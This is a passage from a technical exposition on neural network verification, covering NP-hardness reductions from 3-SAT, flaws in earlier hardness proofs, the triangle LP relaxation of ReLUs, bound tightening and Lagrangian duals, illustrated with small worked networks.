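Without a certificate, an algorithm can try all 2ᵏ phase patterns of k ReLUs, which takes polynomial time if k is bounded by a constant. The same holds if only the number of unstable neurons is bounded, since interval arithmetic can first find the stable neurons and fix their phases.

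### Turning a logical formula into a network

We can prove hardness by translating a known NP-complete problem, usually 3-SAT, into verification. The input to 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true.

Sälzer and Lange give a translation that needs a single hidden layer and inputs between 0 and 1. Each variable becomes one input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A literal has the value x if it is the variable itself and 1 − x if it is the negation. Let s be the sum of the three literal values in a clause. The clause contributes

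1 − ReLU(1 − s)

to the output, which is 1 when s ≥ 1 and less than 1 otherwise. At inputs of exactly 0 or 1, s counts the true literals, so the clause contributes 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

The clause terms alone are not enough because the region also contains fractions. At x = 1/2 for every variable, each clause has s = 3/2 and contributes 1, whatever the formula is. Every variable therefore adds a second term,

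ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x) − 1/2.

The two ReLUs add up to |x − 1/2|, so the term is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and negative in between, where it equals minus the distance from x to the nearer endpoint.

With m clauses, the output is at most m. It equals m exactly when every variable term is 0 and every clause term is 1, which means that the inputs are all 0 or 1 and make every clause true. The output can therefore reach m exactly when the formula is satisfiable. With n variables, the network has 2n + m ReLUs, and a computer can construct it in time nearly linear in the length of the formula.

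Consider the formula

(p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r) and (not p or q or not r).

Its network has nine ReLUs and computes

3 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) − ReLU(p + q − r − 1) − ReLU(p − q + r − 1),

plus the three variable terms.

| Input (p, q, r) | Clause sums s | Clause terms | Variable terms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
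| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 1, 1, 1.2 | 3 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The first row reaches 3, so the formula is satisfiable, with p true and the other two variables false. The last two rows meet all three clause conditions with fractional values, but their variable terms keep the totals below 3.

To state this as a verification query, let the margin be m minus the output. The margin is never negative, and it reaches zero for some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The property "the margin is positive everywhere" therefore holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so a polynomial-time complete verifier would decide 3-SAT in polynomial time.

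### Why a fast lower bound must sometimes be loose

If the formula is unsatisfiable and each clause uses three different variables, the minimum margin is at least 1. (3-SAT stays NP-complete under this restriction.) Rounding every coordinate of an input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that makes some clause false. Each of that clause's three literals has value 0 after rounding, so its value before rounding was the distance t that its variable moved. The clause therefore adds at least 1 − t₁ − t₂ − t₃ to the margin, while the terms for its three variables add t₁ + t₂ + t₃. Together they add at least 1, and no other term in the margin is negative.

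So the exact minimum E of such a network is either 0 or at least 1. Subtracting 1/2 from the margin moves both cases away from zero, so it doesn't matter whether a verifier counts a margin of exactly zero as safe.

The gap also limits every incomplete method. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always returned a lower bound B less than 1 below E on these networks. Then B would be positive for every unsatisfiable formula and at most zero for every satisfiable one, so the algorithm would decide 3-SAT. Unless P = NP, any lower bound computed in polynomial time is therefore off by at least 1 on some of these networks. Multiplying the margin by 1,000 raises this minimum error to 1,000. The triangle LP runs in polynomial time, so it must have a relaxation gap on some of these networks, as must any polynomial-time replacement.

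### The flaw in the first hardness proof

Katz and colleagues also started from 3-SAT, and they too needed something to keep the inputs near 0 and 1. As Sälzer and Lange describe the construction, it used

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

with a small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Katz and colleagues claimed that this holds only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. But with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.2, both ReLUs output zero and the check passes. In fact, it passes for every x in [0, 1].

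The error breaks the proof because the network can accept an unsatisfiable formula. One example is the formula made of all eight clauses that can be formed from p, q and r by negating any selection of them. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, but at p = q = r = 1/2 all eight clause terms equal 1 and the faulty check passes. With the corrected variable terms, the output at that point is 6.5, and the highest output anywhere is 7, below the required 8.

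Sälzer and Lange accepted the result but disputed the argument for it. Katz and colleagues repaired the hardness half of the proof differently in an extended version of their paper, but that version still lacked the bound on the length of the input. A 2018 proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska had a related problem. It treated every negative number as "false", but adding 2 to −3 gives a negative number, while adding 2 to −1 gives a positive one.

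### How simple the hard networks are

The 3-SAT network has one hidden layer, one output and a box as its input region, so limiting the depth or the number of outputs doesn't make verification easy. Sälzer and Lange show that verification also remains NP-hard when each ReLU has at most one input with a nonzero weight. In that version, the ReLUs only keep the variables at 0 or 1, and each clause becomes a separate linear output that must be at least 1.

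Verification also remains NP-hard when every weight and bias must be −c, 0 or d, for any fixed positive rational numbers c and d. This holds for networks with eight layers and two inputs per variable. If c = d and the input region may have linear constraints that link several inputs, the problem is NP-hard even without 0 as an allowed value.

Sälzer and Lange conclude that a practically useful class of networks with polynomial-time verification is unlikely to exist. This conclusion is reasonable for classes defined by layers, connections or permitted weights. It is weaker for trained networks, since a network's weights can include −c, 0 and d without the network encoding a hard formula.

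### Approximate answers

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. The 3-SAT margin shows how this can happen for a minimum. Since the minimum is either 0 or at least 1, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a million still distinguishes zero from a positive number.

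Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, had already proved a hardness result for a different quantity, the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it, measured in the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates). Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of this quantity within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.

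The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element. The network has one input for each of the d available sets, and all inputs start at zero. A set counts as chosen when its input exceeds 1 − 1/d. For each element, one unit takes the maximum over the sets that contain it. The output takes the minimum over all elements, so it is positive only when the chosen sets cover everything. If the smallest cover has k sets, the smallest total input change that makes the output positive therefore lies between k(1 − 1/d) and k. An accurate estimate of this change would also be an accurate estimate of k, and approximating k within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n is known to be NP-hard.

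The factor depends on how units are counted. The proof counts each maximum or minimum as a single unit, but building one from ReLUs takes more neurons. If the number of neurons grows polynomially, ln n changes only by a constant factor, so the growth is still logarithmic, though the constant in front may change.

### Few inputs, narrow layers

One way to verify a ReLU network with few inputs is to list the regions of input space on which it is affine and solve one LP on each. In the small network, three lines through the origin cut the square into six such regions. In general, Froese and colleagues bound the number of regions by order n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. This bound is polynomial in n if d and ℓ are fixed, but the exponent grows quickly with d and ℓ. With one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and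 ten inputs, the bound is on the order of 10³⁰ regions.

A running time such as 2ᵈn³, where d affects only the factor in front and not the power of n, would be better. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, deciding whether the output is ever positive is not fixed-parameter tractable in d, even for one hidden layer. They translate the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a graph into a network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to k. They also show that the listing method is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that 3-SAT has no algorithm that runs in less than exponential time. When the depth may grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

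In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove that verification remains NP-complete for networks with at most four neurons in each hidden layer, as long as the networks can be deep. Their proof uses a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The number of layers grows with the number of steps the machine takes.

Bournez and colleagues store a tape of zeros and ones in a single number by writing each 0 as the base-4 digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape 011 becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64. Ordinary binary fractions would not work, because the different tapes 0111… and 1 would both be stored as the same number, 1/2. Skipping the digits 0 and 2 also leaves a gap between numbers that begin with different symbols, so a continuous function can read off the first symbol.

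Most points in the input box, however, don't encode a tape, and such a point could produce a "violation" that corresponds to no run of the machine. Two of the four coordinates hold the tape and the machine's state, and a third is working space. The fourth accumulates a warning whenever the simulation reads an invalid digit, and later steps can't erase it. The query then accepts only outputs with no warning. Suppose the same narrow block runs repeatedly with no limit on the number of repetitions, as a controller in a feedback loop might. Whether it ever reaches a given set of states is then undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in all cases.

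### Random noise in the weights

The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, and the difficulty might depend on exact coincidences among them that a tiny change would destroy. Similarly, the simplex method for solving LPs takes exponential time on specially built instances, but its expected time is polynomial once those instances receive small random perturbations.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) argues that exact verification remains hard even when small random noise is added to the network's parameters. An adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time for every such starting network, randomised polynomial-time algorithms could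 solve all problems in NP, which most researchers consider very unlikely. The networks again have one hidden layer, and each hidden neuron has at most three inputs.

The 3-SAT margin above would fail under this noise on large formulas, because its satisfiable and unsatisfiable cases can differ by only 1, while the total effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian's network is equivalent, up to scale, to the same margin with each variable's term multiplied by the number of times the variable occurs. The rounding argument then applies to all false clauses at once, and the minimum margin equals the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

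Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the m clauses false. For these formulas, the minimum margin is either 0 or at least m/10, and the query is whether it exceeds m/20. The distance to this threshold and the typical effect of the noise are both proportional to m, but at this noise level the effect of the noise is smaller. Soltanalian shows that the noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.0003 for 64 clauses.

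This is a technical report by a single author, who says he made substantial use of language models to explore and check the proof and to draft the text. The identity for the minimum margin is easy to confirm by hand, and it matched a MIP solver on 18 random formulas to within rounding error. Those checks don't cover the probability estimates or the final step about running times, so the theorem should count as provisional until other specialists have examined it. The theorem also leaves open whether larger noise would help.

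### Trained networks

Worst-case hardness means that every complete verifier is slow on some networks, assuming P ≠ NP, but those networks need not resemble trained ones. In the 3-SAT network, every hidden neuron is unstable over the box, since x − 1/2 ranges from −1/2 to 1/2 and 1 − s from −2 to 1. In the digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified fastest, only about one neuron in forty was unstable.

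The solver was fast because its bounds left it little to branch on. They wouldn't reduce branching this way for a formula built to be hard. The polynomial-time result for a bounded number of unstable neurons doesn't explain the speed, because trying every phase pattern would still take far too long.

Exact verification remains NP-complete even when the input region is small, because multiplying the first-layer weights by 5 and adjusting the biases fits the 3-SAT network into a box of width 0.2. A small region helps when the weights are also moderate.

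Weng and colleagues give another example of the gap between worst-case theory and practice. On small networks where Reluplex could find the exact smallest change, their fast lower bounds were within a factor of two to three of it, although no theorem guarantees such a factor in general. Soltanalian leaves open whether the margins that training produces make exact verification easier. The computation needed for an exact answer should therefore be measured for each trained network.

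## The triangle relaxation and its linear program

When an exact answer takes too long, a verifier can compute a lower bound with a linear program instead. Allowing each binary variable to take any value between 0 and 1 turns the mixed-integer program into a linear program. A MIP solver solves this linear program at the start of its search, and an incomplete verifier can stop there.

### From the binary variable to a triangle

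Consider one unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u. Of the four inequalities that encode it, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z don't contain δ. The other two limit δ from opposite sides:

a ≤ uδ means δ ≥ a/u,

a ≤ z − l(1 − δ) means δ ≤ (z − l − a)/(−l).

Some δ satisfies both exactly when a/u ≤ (z − l − a)/(−l). Multiplying both sides by the positive number −lu and collecting the terms in a gives a(u − l) ≤ u(z − l). The relaxed neuron therefore satisfies three inequalities without δ:

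a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

We also need the converse, that every pair (z, a) allowed by these inequalities, with z between l and u, comes from some δ. We can take δ = a/u. The third inequality keeps a at or below u, so δ lies between 0 and 1, and reversing the calculation above gives the two original inequalities. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves both directions this way.

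The three inequalities predate this derivation. Ehlers (2017) wrote them down directly, without a binary variable, in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Tjeng and colleagues note that relaxing their own encoding gives his relaxation. Ehlers used it inside a complete verifier, where a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false assignments satisfying a logical formula, chooses phases for the neurons. Before each new choice, an LP solver checks whether the triangles and the phases chosen so far still allow a violation. If they don't, the verifier discards every way of completing those phases.

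In the (z, a) plane, the inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph of the ReLU forms the two lower sides, and the third side joins the graph's endpoints. The triangle is the convex hull of the graph, because any convex set that contains the graph must contain the three corners and therefore the whole triangle. So if we know only that z lies between l and u, no convex relaxation of the neuron can be tighter.

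Ehlers relaxed max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs, in a similar way. He called these constraints the tightest possible too, but they can be tightened because they don't use the inputs' upper bounds. For two inputs between 0 and 1, they allow an output of 2 when both inputs are 1, although the correct output is 1. Salman and colleagues point out that his ReLU relaxation is optimal but his max-pooling relaxation is not.

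### How large the triangle is

The side along the horizontal axis has length |l|, and the opposite corner is at height u, so the area is u|l|/2. For the LP, however, the more useful number is the vertical error, the amount by which the relaxed a can exceed max(0, z). To the left of zero, this is the height of the upper side, u(z − l)/(u − l), which grows with z. To the right of zero, it is the height of the upper side minus z, which simplifies to |l|(u − z)/(u − l) and shrinks as z grows. The largest error is therefore at z = 0, where it equals

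u|l|/(u − l).

This is also the intercept when one writes the upper side in slope-intercept form, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) does.

| l | u | Area | Largest vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| −10 | 1 | 5 | 0.91 |
| −0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.095 |

Doubling both limits doubles the error and quadruples the area. The fourth triangle has two and a half times the area of the second, yet its error is smaller, because the error is always less than both u and |l|. An unstable neuron with one limit close to zero therefore adds little error, however far the other limit is from zero. Tightening whichever limit is closer to zero also reduces the error more. In the last row, raising l from −0.1 to −0.05 cuts the error to 0.049, while lowering u from 2 to 1 only cuts it to 0.091.

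All of this error comes from the triangle's upper side, because the two lower sides coincide with the ReLU. For a given z, the smallest a in the triangle is therefore the correct output.

### The linear program of the small network

The triangle LP replaces each unstable ReLU with its three inequalities and keeps everything else: the weighted sums, the input region and the equations for stable neurons. In the small network, the first two pre-activations range over [−2, 2] and the third over [−1, 1], so the program is to minimise

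c − a₁ − a₂ + a₃

over x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], subject to

a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂, a₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1,

a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂, a₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1,

a₃ ≥ 0, a₃ ≥ x₁, a₃ ≤ (x₁ + 1)/2.

The margin falls as a₁ and a₂ rise, so both go to their upper limits. When we add these limits, x₂ cancels and the sum is x₁ + 2. The margin rises with a₃, which therefore drops to max(0, x₁), its true value. This leaves

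c − (x₁ + 2) + max(0, x₁),

which equals c − 2 when x₁ is zero or more, and is larger when x₁ is negative. The LP bound T is therefore c − 2, compared with c − 4 from interval arithmetic and a true minimum of c − 1.

The LP proves the property whenever c > 2, while interval arithmetic needs c > 4. Between c = 1 and c = 2, the property is true but the LP cannot prove it. With c = 1.5, for example, the lowest margin over all inputs is 0.5, but the LP returns −0.5. It reaches this value at x₁ = x₂ = 0 with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and a₃ = 0. At that input, all three neurons in the real network output zero and the margin is 1.5.

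When the LP bound is negative, the input from the LP solution is still a good place to look for a counterexample. The small LP has many optimal solutions, one for every input with x₁ ≥ 0. At the corners of this set, x₂ is 1 or −1 and the real margin is c − 1, the true minimum. If c = 0.5 and the solver returns a corner, running the network once on that input disproves the property. The solver may instead return a point in the middle, such as (0.5, 0), where the real margin is higher, at c − 0.5.

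In a network with one hidden layer, the vertical errors also bound the relaxation gap. On the input from the LP solution, the real network's margin is at least E, and it exceeds T only because some relaxed neurons had outputs above their true values. The gap E − T is therefore at most the sum, over neurons with negative coefficients, of the neuron's largest vertical error times the absolute value of its coefficient. In the small network this sum is 1 + 1 = 2, and the actual gap is 1.

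### Why separate hulls don't give the hull of the network

Each triangle is the best possible relaxation of its own neuron, and the intervals are exact, but combining the triangles still makes the LP bound 1 too low.

The true output a₁ reaches the upper side of its triangle only where z₁ is −2 or 2, which happens at the inputs (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The true output a₂ reaches its upper side only at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No input puts both true outputs on their upper sides, but the LP can put both a₁ and a₂ there at once, because its constraints link the two triangles only through x₁ and x₂.

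One might suspect that the LP solution is an average of several real runs, which any convex relaxation would have to allow. It isn't. Every real run of the small network satisfies

a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 1,

as the calculation of the exact minimum showed. The inequality is linear, so every average of real runs satisfies it too. The LP solution at x₁ = x₂ = 0 has a₁ + a₂ = 2, which exceeds 1, so it lies outside the convex hull of the network's runs.

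Minimising the margin over that hull would give the exact answer, since a linear function over the hull of a set is lowest at a point of the set. But we shouldn't expect to find a description of the hull that we can always compute and optimise over in polynomial time, because that would make verification easy. In the small network, adding the single inequality above to the LP raises its bound to c − 1. Constraints like this, which link several neurons, are one way to get relaxations tighter than the triangle.

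Salman and colleagues prove that, for a whole layer of ReLUs, the triangles together form the convex hull if the pre-activations can vary independently over their intervals. In the small network, the pre-activations cannot vary independently because z₁ + z₂ = 2z₃. The LP keeps this equation, but each triangle also has to cover combinations of pre-activations that the equation rules out. Salman and colleagues state that, for networks with several hidden layers, the hull of the whole network is smaller than the LP's feasible set, even with the tightest intermediate bounds. The small network shows that the hull can be smaller even with a single hidden layer.

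A single neuron can also have a smaller hull once we take its inputs into account. At the input (1, −1), z₁ is zero and the triangle allows a₁ to be as high as 1. The hull over x₁, x₂ and a₁ allows only a₁ = 0 there, because this input is a corner of the box and so isn't an average of other inputs in the box. Tjeng and colleagues note that their encoding gives the hull in terms of z and a, but can be tightened when z is a weighted sum of earlier variables.

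### Computing the intermediate bounds

The upper side of each triangle depends on l and u, so a verifier has to compute these bounds before it can write down the LP. Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the first hidden layer. Bounds for later layers depend on the relaxed outputs of earlier ones, so the verifier works forward through the network and builds each layer's triangles before it bounds the next layer.

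Interval arithmetic computes these limits with two matrix multiplications per layer, but it treats the neurons in a layer as independent. The more precise method solves two LPs for each neuron, one to minimise its pre-activation and one to maximise it, using the triangles of all earlier layers. *DCEmbed*, a 2026 paper on optimising over trained networks, uses this method in one of its baselines and carries each layer's new limits into the LPs for the next.

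A network with 10,000 neurons after its first hidden layer needs 20,000 LPs for every input region, and the LPs for later layers encode almost the whole network. LPs for the same layer don't depend on each other, so Salman and colleagues ran them in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. Their experiments, which also included exact solving, took more than 22 CPU-years. Progressive tightening avoids many of these LPs.

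Other methods fall between interval arithmetic and the LPs in both computation and precision. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) passes linear inequalities back through the layers, once for each neuron's upper limit and once for its lower limit. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) uses backward passes to tighten the limits in a mixed-integer program. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) lists this kind of backward substitution as the lightweight alternative to LP-based tightening.

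To see how much the methods differ, suppose the margin of the small network, with c = 1.5, is the pre-activation of a neuron in a second hidden layer. Its LP minimum is c − 2, as before. Its LP maximum is c + 0.5, reached at x₁ = x₂ = 0 with a₁ and a₂ at their true values and a₃ at (x₁ + 1)/2, while the true maximum is c.

| Method | Range of the new pre-activation | Largest vertical error of its triangle |
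|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0.5, 1.5] | none, because the neuron is stable |
| Two LPs | [−0.5, 2] | 0.4 |
| Interval arithmetic | [−2.5, 2.5] | 1.25 |

Both approximate methods classify the neuron as unstable and relax it to a triangle, but the triangle from interval arithmetic has about three times the error of the other. This error propagates to any later layers.

### How an early error spreads

Suppose the limits on the first two neurons were [−4, 4] instead of [−2, 2]. They would still be valid, since every true value lies inside them, but the upper sides of the triangles would become

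a₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2 and a₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2.

Their sum is x₁ + 4, and the LP bound falls from c − 2 to c − 4, which is no better than interval arithmetic gives with the correct limits. With the wider triangles, the LPs also give the second-layer neuron the range [−2.5, 2], and its largest vertical error rises from 0.4 to 1.11.

However, widening the third neuron's interval doesn't change the bound c − 2, because minimizing the margin makes a₃ as small as possible and the lower sides of its triangle don't depend on l or u. An interval that is too wide lowers the bound only if raising that neuron's output reduces the margin.

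Interval arithmetic can produce limits of [−4, 4] by itself if the network is deeper. Put two layers before the three neurons. The first computes

p = x₁ + x₂ + 2 and q = x₁ − x₂ + 2,

and the second recovers the inputs, shifted by 2, as (p + q)/2 and (p − q)/2 + 2. None of these four values is ever negative, so the ReLUs change nothing. If we adjust the biases of the three neurons for the shift, the whole network computes the same function as before.

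Interval arithmetic correctly puts p and q in [0, 4]. But in the next layer it treats p and q as independent, so it computes a range of [0, 4] for both shifted inputs, when the true range is [1, 3]. Subtracting the shift then gives [−2, 2] for x₁ and x₂, and the limits on z₁ and z₂ double to [−4, 4]. Another pair of such layers, with larger biases to keep the neurons on, would double them again. After ten pairs, the intervals would be 1,024 times too wide. The two-LP method makes no error here, because the added neurons are all stable and enter the LP as equations.

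This example is artificial, but the same growth occurs in trained networks. Plate, Hahn and colleagues report in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) that limits from interval arithmetic typically grow exponentially with depth. In a trained network with ten hidden layers, solving LPs reduced the limits in the last layer by a factor of about 100. The LP limits still grew exponentially, since every layer with unstable neurons adds some error to the limits used to compute those of the next layer.

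### Tightening the bounds with the property itself

Ehlers computed tighter intermediate bounds by adding a constraint to the LPs that the solution must violate the property, then minimising and maximising every neuron. The new bounds may be wrong for inputs that satisfy the property, but they hold for every violating input, which is enough for checking whether a violation exists. He also suggested repeating the process, since tighter bounds give smaller triangles, which may give still tighter bounds.

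The small network with c = 1.5 shows the effect of repetition. A violation requires a₁ + a₂ − a₃ ≥ 1.5. Under the original triangles, a₁ + a₂ is at most x₁ + 2, so x₁ must be at least −0.5. This raises the lower limit of z₃ from −1 to −0.5, and the lower limits of z₁ and z₂ from −2 to −1.5. The upper limits stay the same. Rebuilding the triangles and solving the LPs again gives the following limits.

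| After round | Lower limit of z₁ and z₂ | Lower limit of z₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1.19 | −0.19 |
| 3 | −0.96 | 0.04 |
| 4 | −0.43 | 0.57 |

After the third round, the third neuron is stable. After the fourth, no point satisfies all the constraints, so no input violates the property. The original LP bound was −0.5, but repeated tightening has proved the property without fixing any neuron's phase.

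The proof takes 25 LPs, six in each round and one to detect that the constraints have become infeasible. Branch and bound would need only seven on this network. Repeated rounds can also fail to prove a true property. With c = 1.2, the property still holds, but the lower limits settle at about −1.33 and −0.33 however many rounds are run.

### Three sources of looseness

Salman and colleagues list three ways a layer-by-layer relaxation loses precision. It relaxes each layer over a box of intervals and so ignores how the pre-activations within that layer depend on one another. It computes the intervals recursively, so loose intervals in early layers loosen those in later layers. It also loses a little precision at every unstable neuron.

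In the small network, ignoring the dependence between neurons accounts for the whole gap between c − 2 and c − 1, because the intervals are exact. The recursive error appears when the limits widen to [−4, 4] and the bound falls by another 2. The loss at unstable neurons is harder to separate from the other two errors, since without unstable neurons there would be no triangles and the LP would be exact. An unstable neuron may also leave the bound unchanged, as a₃ does here.

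Each source suggests a remedy. One can relax several neurons together, compute tighter intermediate bounds, or split an unstable neuron into its two phases. Only tighter intermediate bounds leave the triangle LP in its original form, with three inequalities per unstable neuron.

### Recent measurements of bound tightening

Plate and colleagues measured how much LP-based tightening helps on 1,080 small networks trained to approximate three standard test functions of two variables. The networks had between one and ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons. A third of them used ordinary ReLUs, and the others used ReLUs capped at 2 or 5. For each network, they computed intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic and with two LPs per neuron, then solved the mixed-integer program with Gurobi to find the network's lowest output.

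The LP intervals were on average 0.54 times as wide as those from interval arithmetic, and the share of stable neurons rose by 5.5 percentage points. On problems that Gurobi solved with both sets of bounds, the LP bounds cut the computing time on average to 0.57 times what it was with the interval-arithmetic bounds. However, the number of problems solved within the 300-second limit hardly changed.

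These results may not carry over to robustness queries, because the networks have only two inputs and the input region is the whole domain of the test function instead of a small box around one image. For digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues found fewer possibly unstable neurons in smaller boxes, so the benefit of LP-based tightening may differ for robustness queries.

Plate and colleagues did not use mixed-integer programs to compute the intermediate bounds, although Fischetti and Jo had done so successfully. Citing earlier studies, they argue that computing the tighter bounds this way soon takes more time than it saves in the main problem. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* also describes relaxing the binaries in these subproblems as the usual choice. The difference may be partly that Fischetti and Jo could reuse their bounds for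 many images.

Plate and colleagues also tried to shrink the intervals without solving any LPs for individual neurons. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number s, and dividing its outgoing weights by s, leaves the network's function unchanged. They chose s for each neuron to make the weights and biases small overall. On the ten-layer network, this rescaling reduced the hidden-layer intervals to roughly the size that LP-based tightening gives, but the interval bounds on the output stayed the same.

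Scaling a neuron by s multiplies l, u and the triangle's vertical error by s, and the outgoing weights then divide the error by s. The triangle LP therefore returns the same T before and after scaling, even if all the hidden intervals become a hundred times narrower. Narrower intervals are evidence of a tighter relaxation only when the weights are the same.

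## Lagrangian duals of the verification problem

A general LP solver treats the triangle LP as one large system of constraints, which makes it slow on big networks. A Lagrangian dual replaces the equations that link the variables with penalties, so that we can minimise over each variable separately. This gives lower bounds on the same margin using little more than multiplications by the network's weight matrices.

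### Multipliers for the weighted sums and the ReLUs

For a network with K hidden layers, the margin is y = g·a⁽ᴷ⁾ + c, where the vector g holds the coefficients of the last hidden layer. In the small network, K = 1 and g = (−1, −1, 1).

The exact problem contains two kinds of equation, the weighted sums and the ReLUs. Dvijotham and colleagues replace both kinds with penalties. Let μ be the multipliers of the weighted sums and, from here on, let λ be those of the ReLUs only. The margin plus all the penalties is the Lagrangian:

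g·a⁽ᴷ⁾ + c + Σₖ μ⁽ᵏ⁾·(z⁽ᵏ⁾ − W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ − b⁽ᵏ⁾) + Σₖ λ⁽ᵏ⁾·(a⁽ᵏ⁾ − max(0, z⁽ᵏ⁾)).

The signs follow Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), who restate this dual as a lower bound in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*.

The bound D(μ, λ) is the minimum of the Lagrangian over all inputs x in the region, all pre-activations z between l and u, and all outputs a between max(0, l) and max(0, u). The exact problem doesn't need the limits on z and a, because every forward pass from an input in the region satisfies them. The dual no longer enforces the network's equations as constraints, so without these limits z would be unbounded and the minimum would be minus infinity for most multipliers.

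By weak duality, D(μ, λ) ≤ E for any multipliers. To compute D, we collect the terms that belong to each variable:

- Each input has a coefficient from −W⁽¹⁾ᵀμ⁽¹⁾. Over a box, it goes to its lower end if the coefficient is positive and to its upper end if it is negative.
- Each output a has the coefficient λ − v, where v is the neuron's entry in W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ᵀμ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, or in −g for the last hidden layer. It also goes to one end of its range.
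- Each pre-activation contributes μz − λ max(0, z). This function is linear on either side of zero, so its minimum occurs at l, 0 or u. For an unstable neuron, the minimum is the smallest of μl, 0 and (μ − λ)u. For a stable neuron, the function has no bend and only l and u matter.

Adding these minima to the constant c − Σₖ μ⁽ᵏ⁾·b⁽ᵏ⁾ gives D. Computing D takes thousands of separate minimisations that each compare two or three numbers, whereas the original problem had thousands of linked variables.

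If the input region allows changes to at most k pixels, only the first item differs. One computes how far each pixel alone could lower the sum, then adds up the k largest reductions.

### Multipliers for the small network

The small network has no biases, and its input term is −|μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃| − |μ₁ − μ₂|. With λ = (1, 1, −1), the coefficients of the three outputs are −1 + 1, −1 + 1 and 1 − 1. These are all zero, so only the pre-activations and the inputs remain.

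| μ | z₁ term | z₂ term | z₃ term | Input term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | c − 4 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | c − 3 |
| (1/2, 1/2, −1) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | c − 2 |

The first row equals the interval bound, which the dual also gives when λ is zero.

In the last row, the first neuron's term is z₁/2 − max(0, z₁) = −|z₁|/2, which is lowest at both ends of [−2, 2]. The second neuron has the same term. The third has −z₃ + max(0, z₃), which is never negative. The coefficient of x₁ is −(1/2 + 1/2 − 1) = 0, so the inputs contribute nothing.

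These multipliers work well because they use the equation z₁ + z₂ = 2z₃, which interval arithmetic does not use. They add (z₁ + z₂)/2 − z₃ to the margin. This term is zero for every actual input, but it is positive at some combinations of values that interval arithmetic allows and no input produces. At z₁ = z₂ = 2 and z₃ = 0, where the interval bound reaches its minimum of c − 4, it adds 2.

The bound still depends on the intervals. If the intervals for the first two neurons were [−4, 4], the same multipliers would give −2 for each neuron and a bound of c − 4, which matches the triangle LP's bound with those intervals.

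### Supergradient ascent

Finding good multipliers is a concave maximisation problem. For any fixed x, z and a, the Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers, and D is concave because it is the minimum of these linear functions. Any local maximum of D is therefore a global one. But D has kinks wherever the minimising values of x, z and a change, so ordinary gradient methods don't apply directly.

The standard method uses a supergradient, the slope of a linear function that touches D at the current multipliers and lies on or above it everywhere else. Computing D already gives one. Let x*, z* and a* be values that attain the minimum. With these values held fixed, the Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers, and its slopes are the amounts by which the equations fail:

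z* − Wa* − b for μ, and a* − max(0, z*) for λ.

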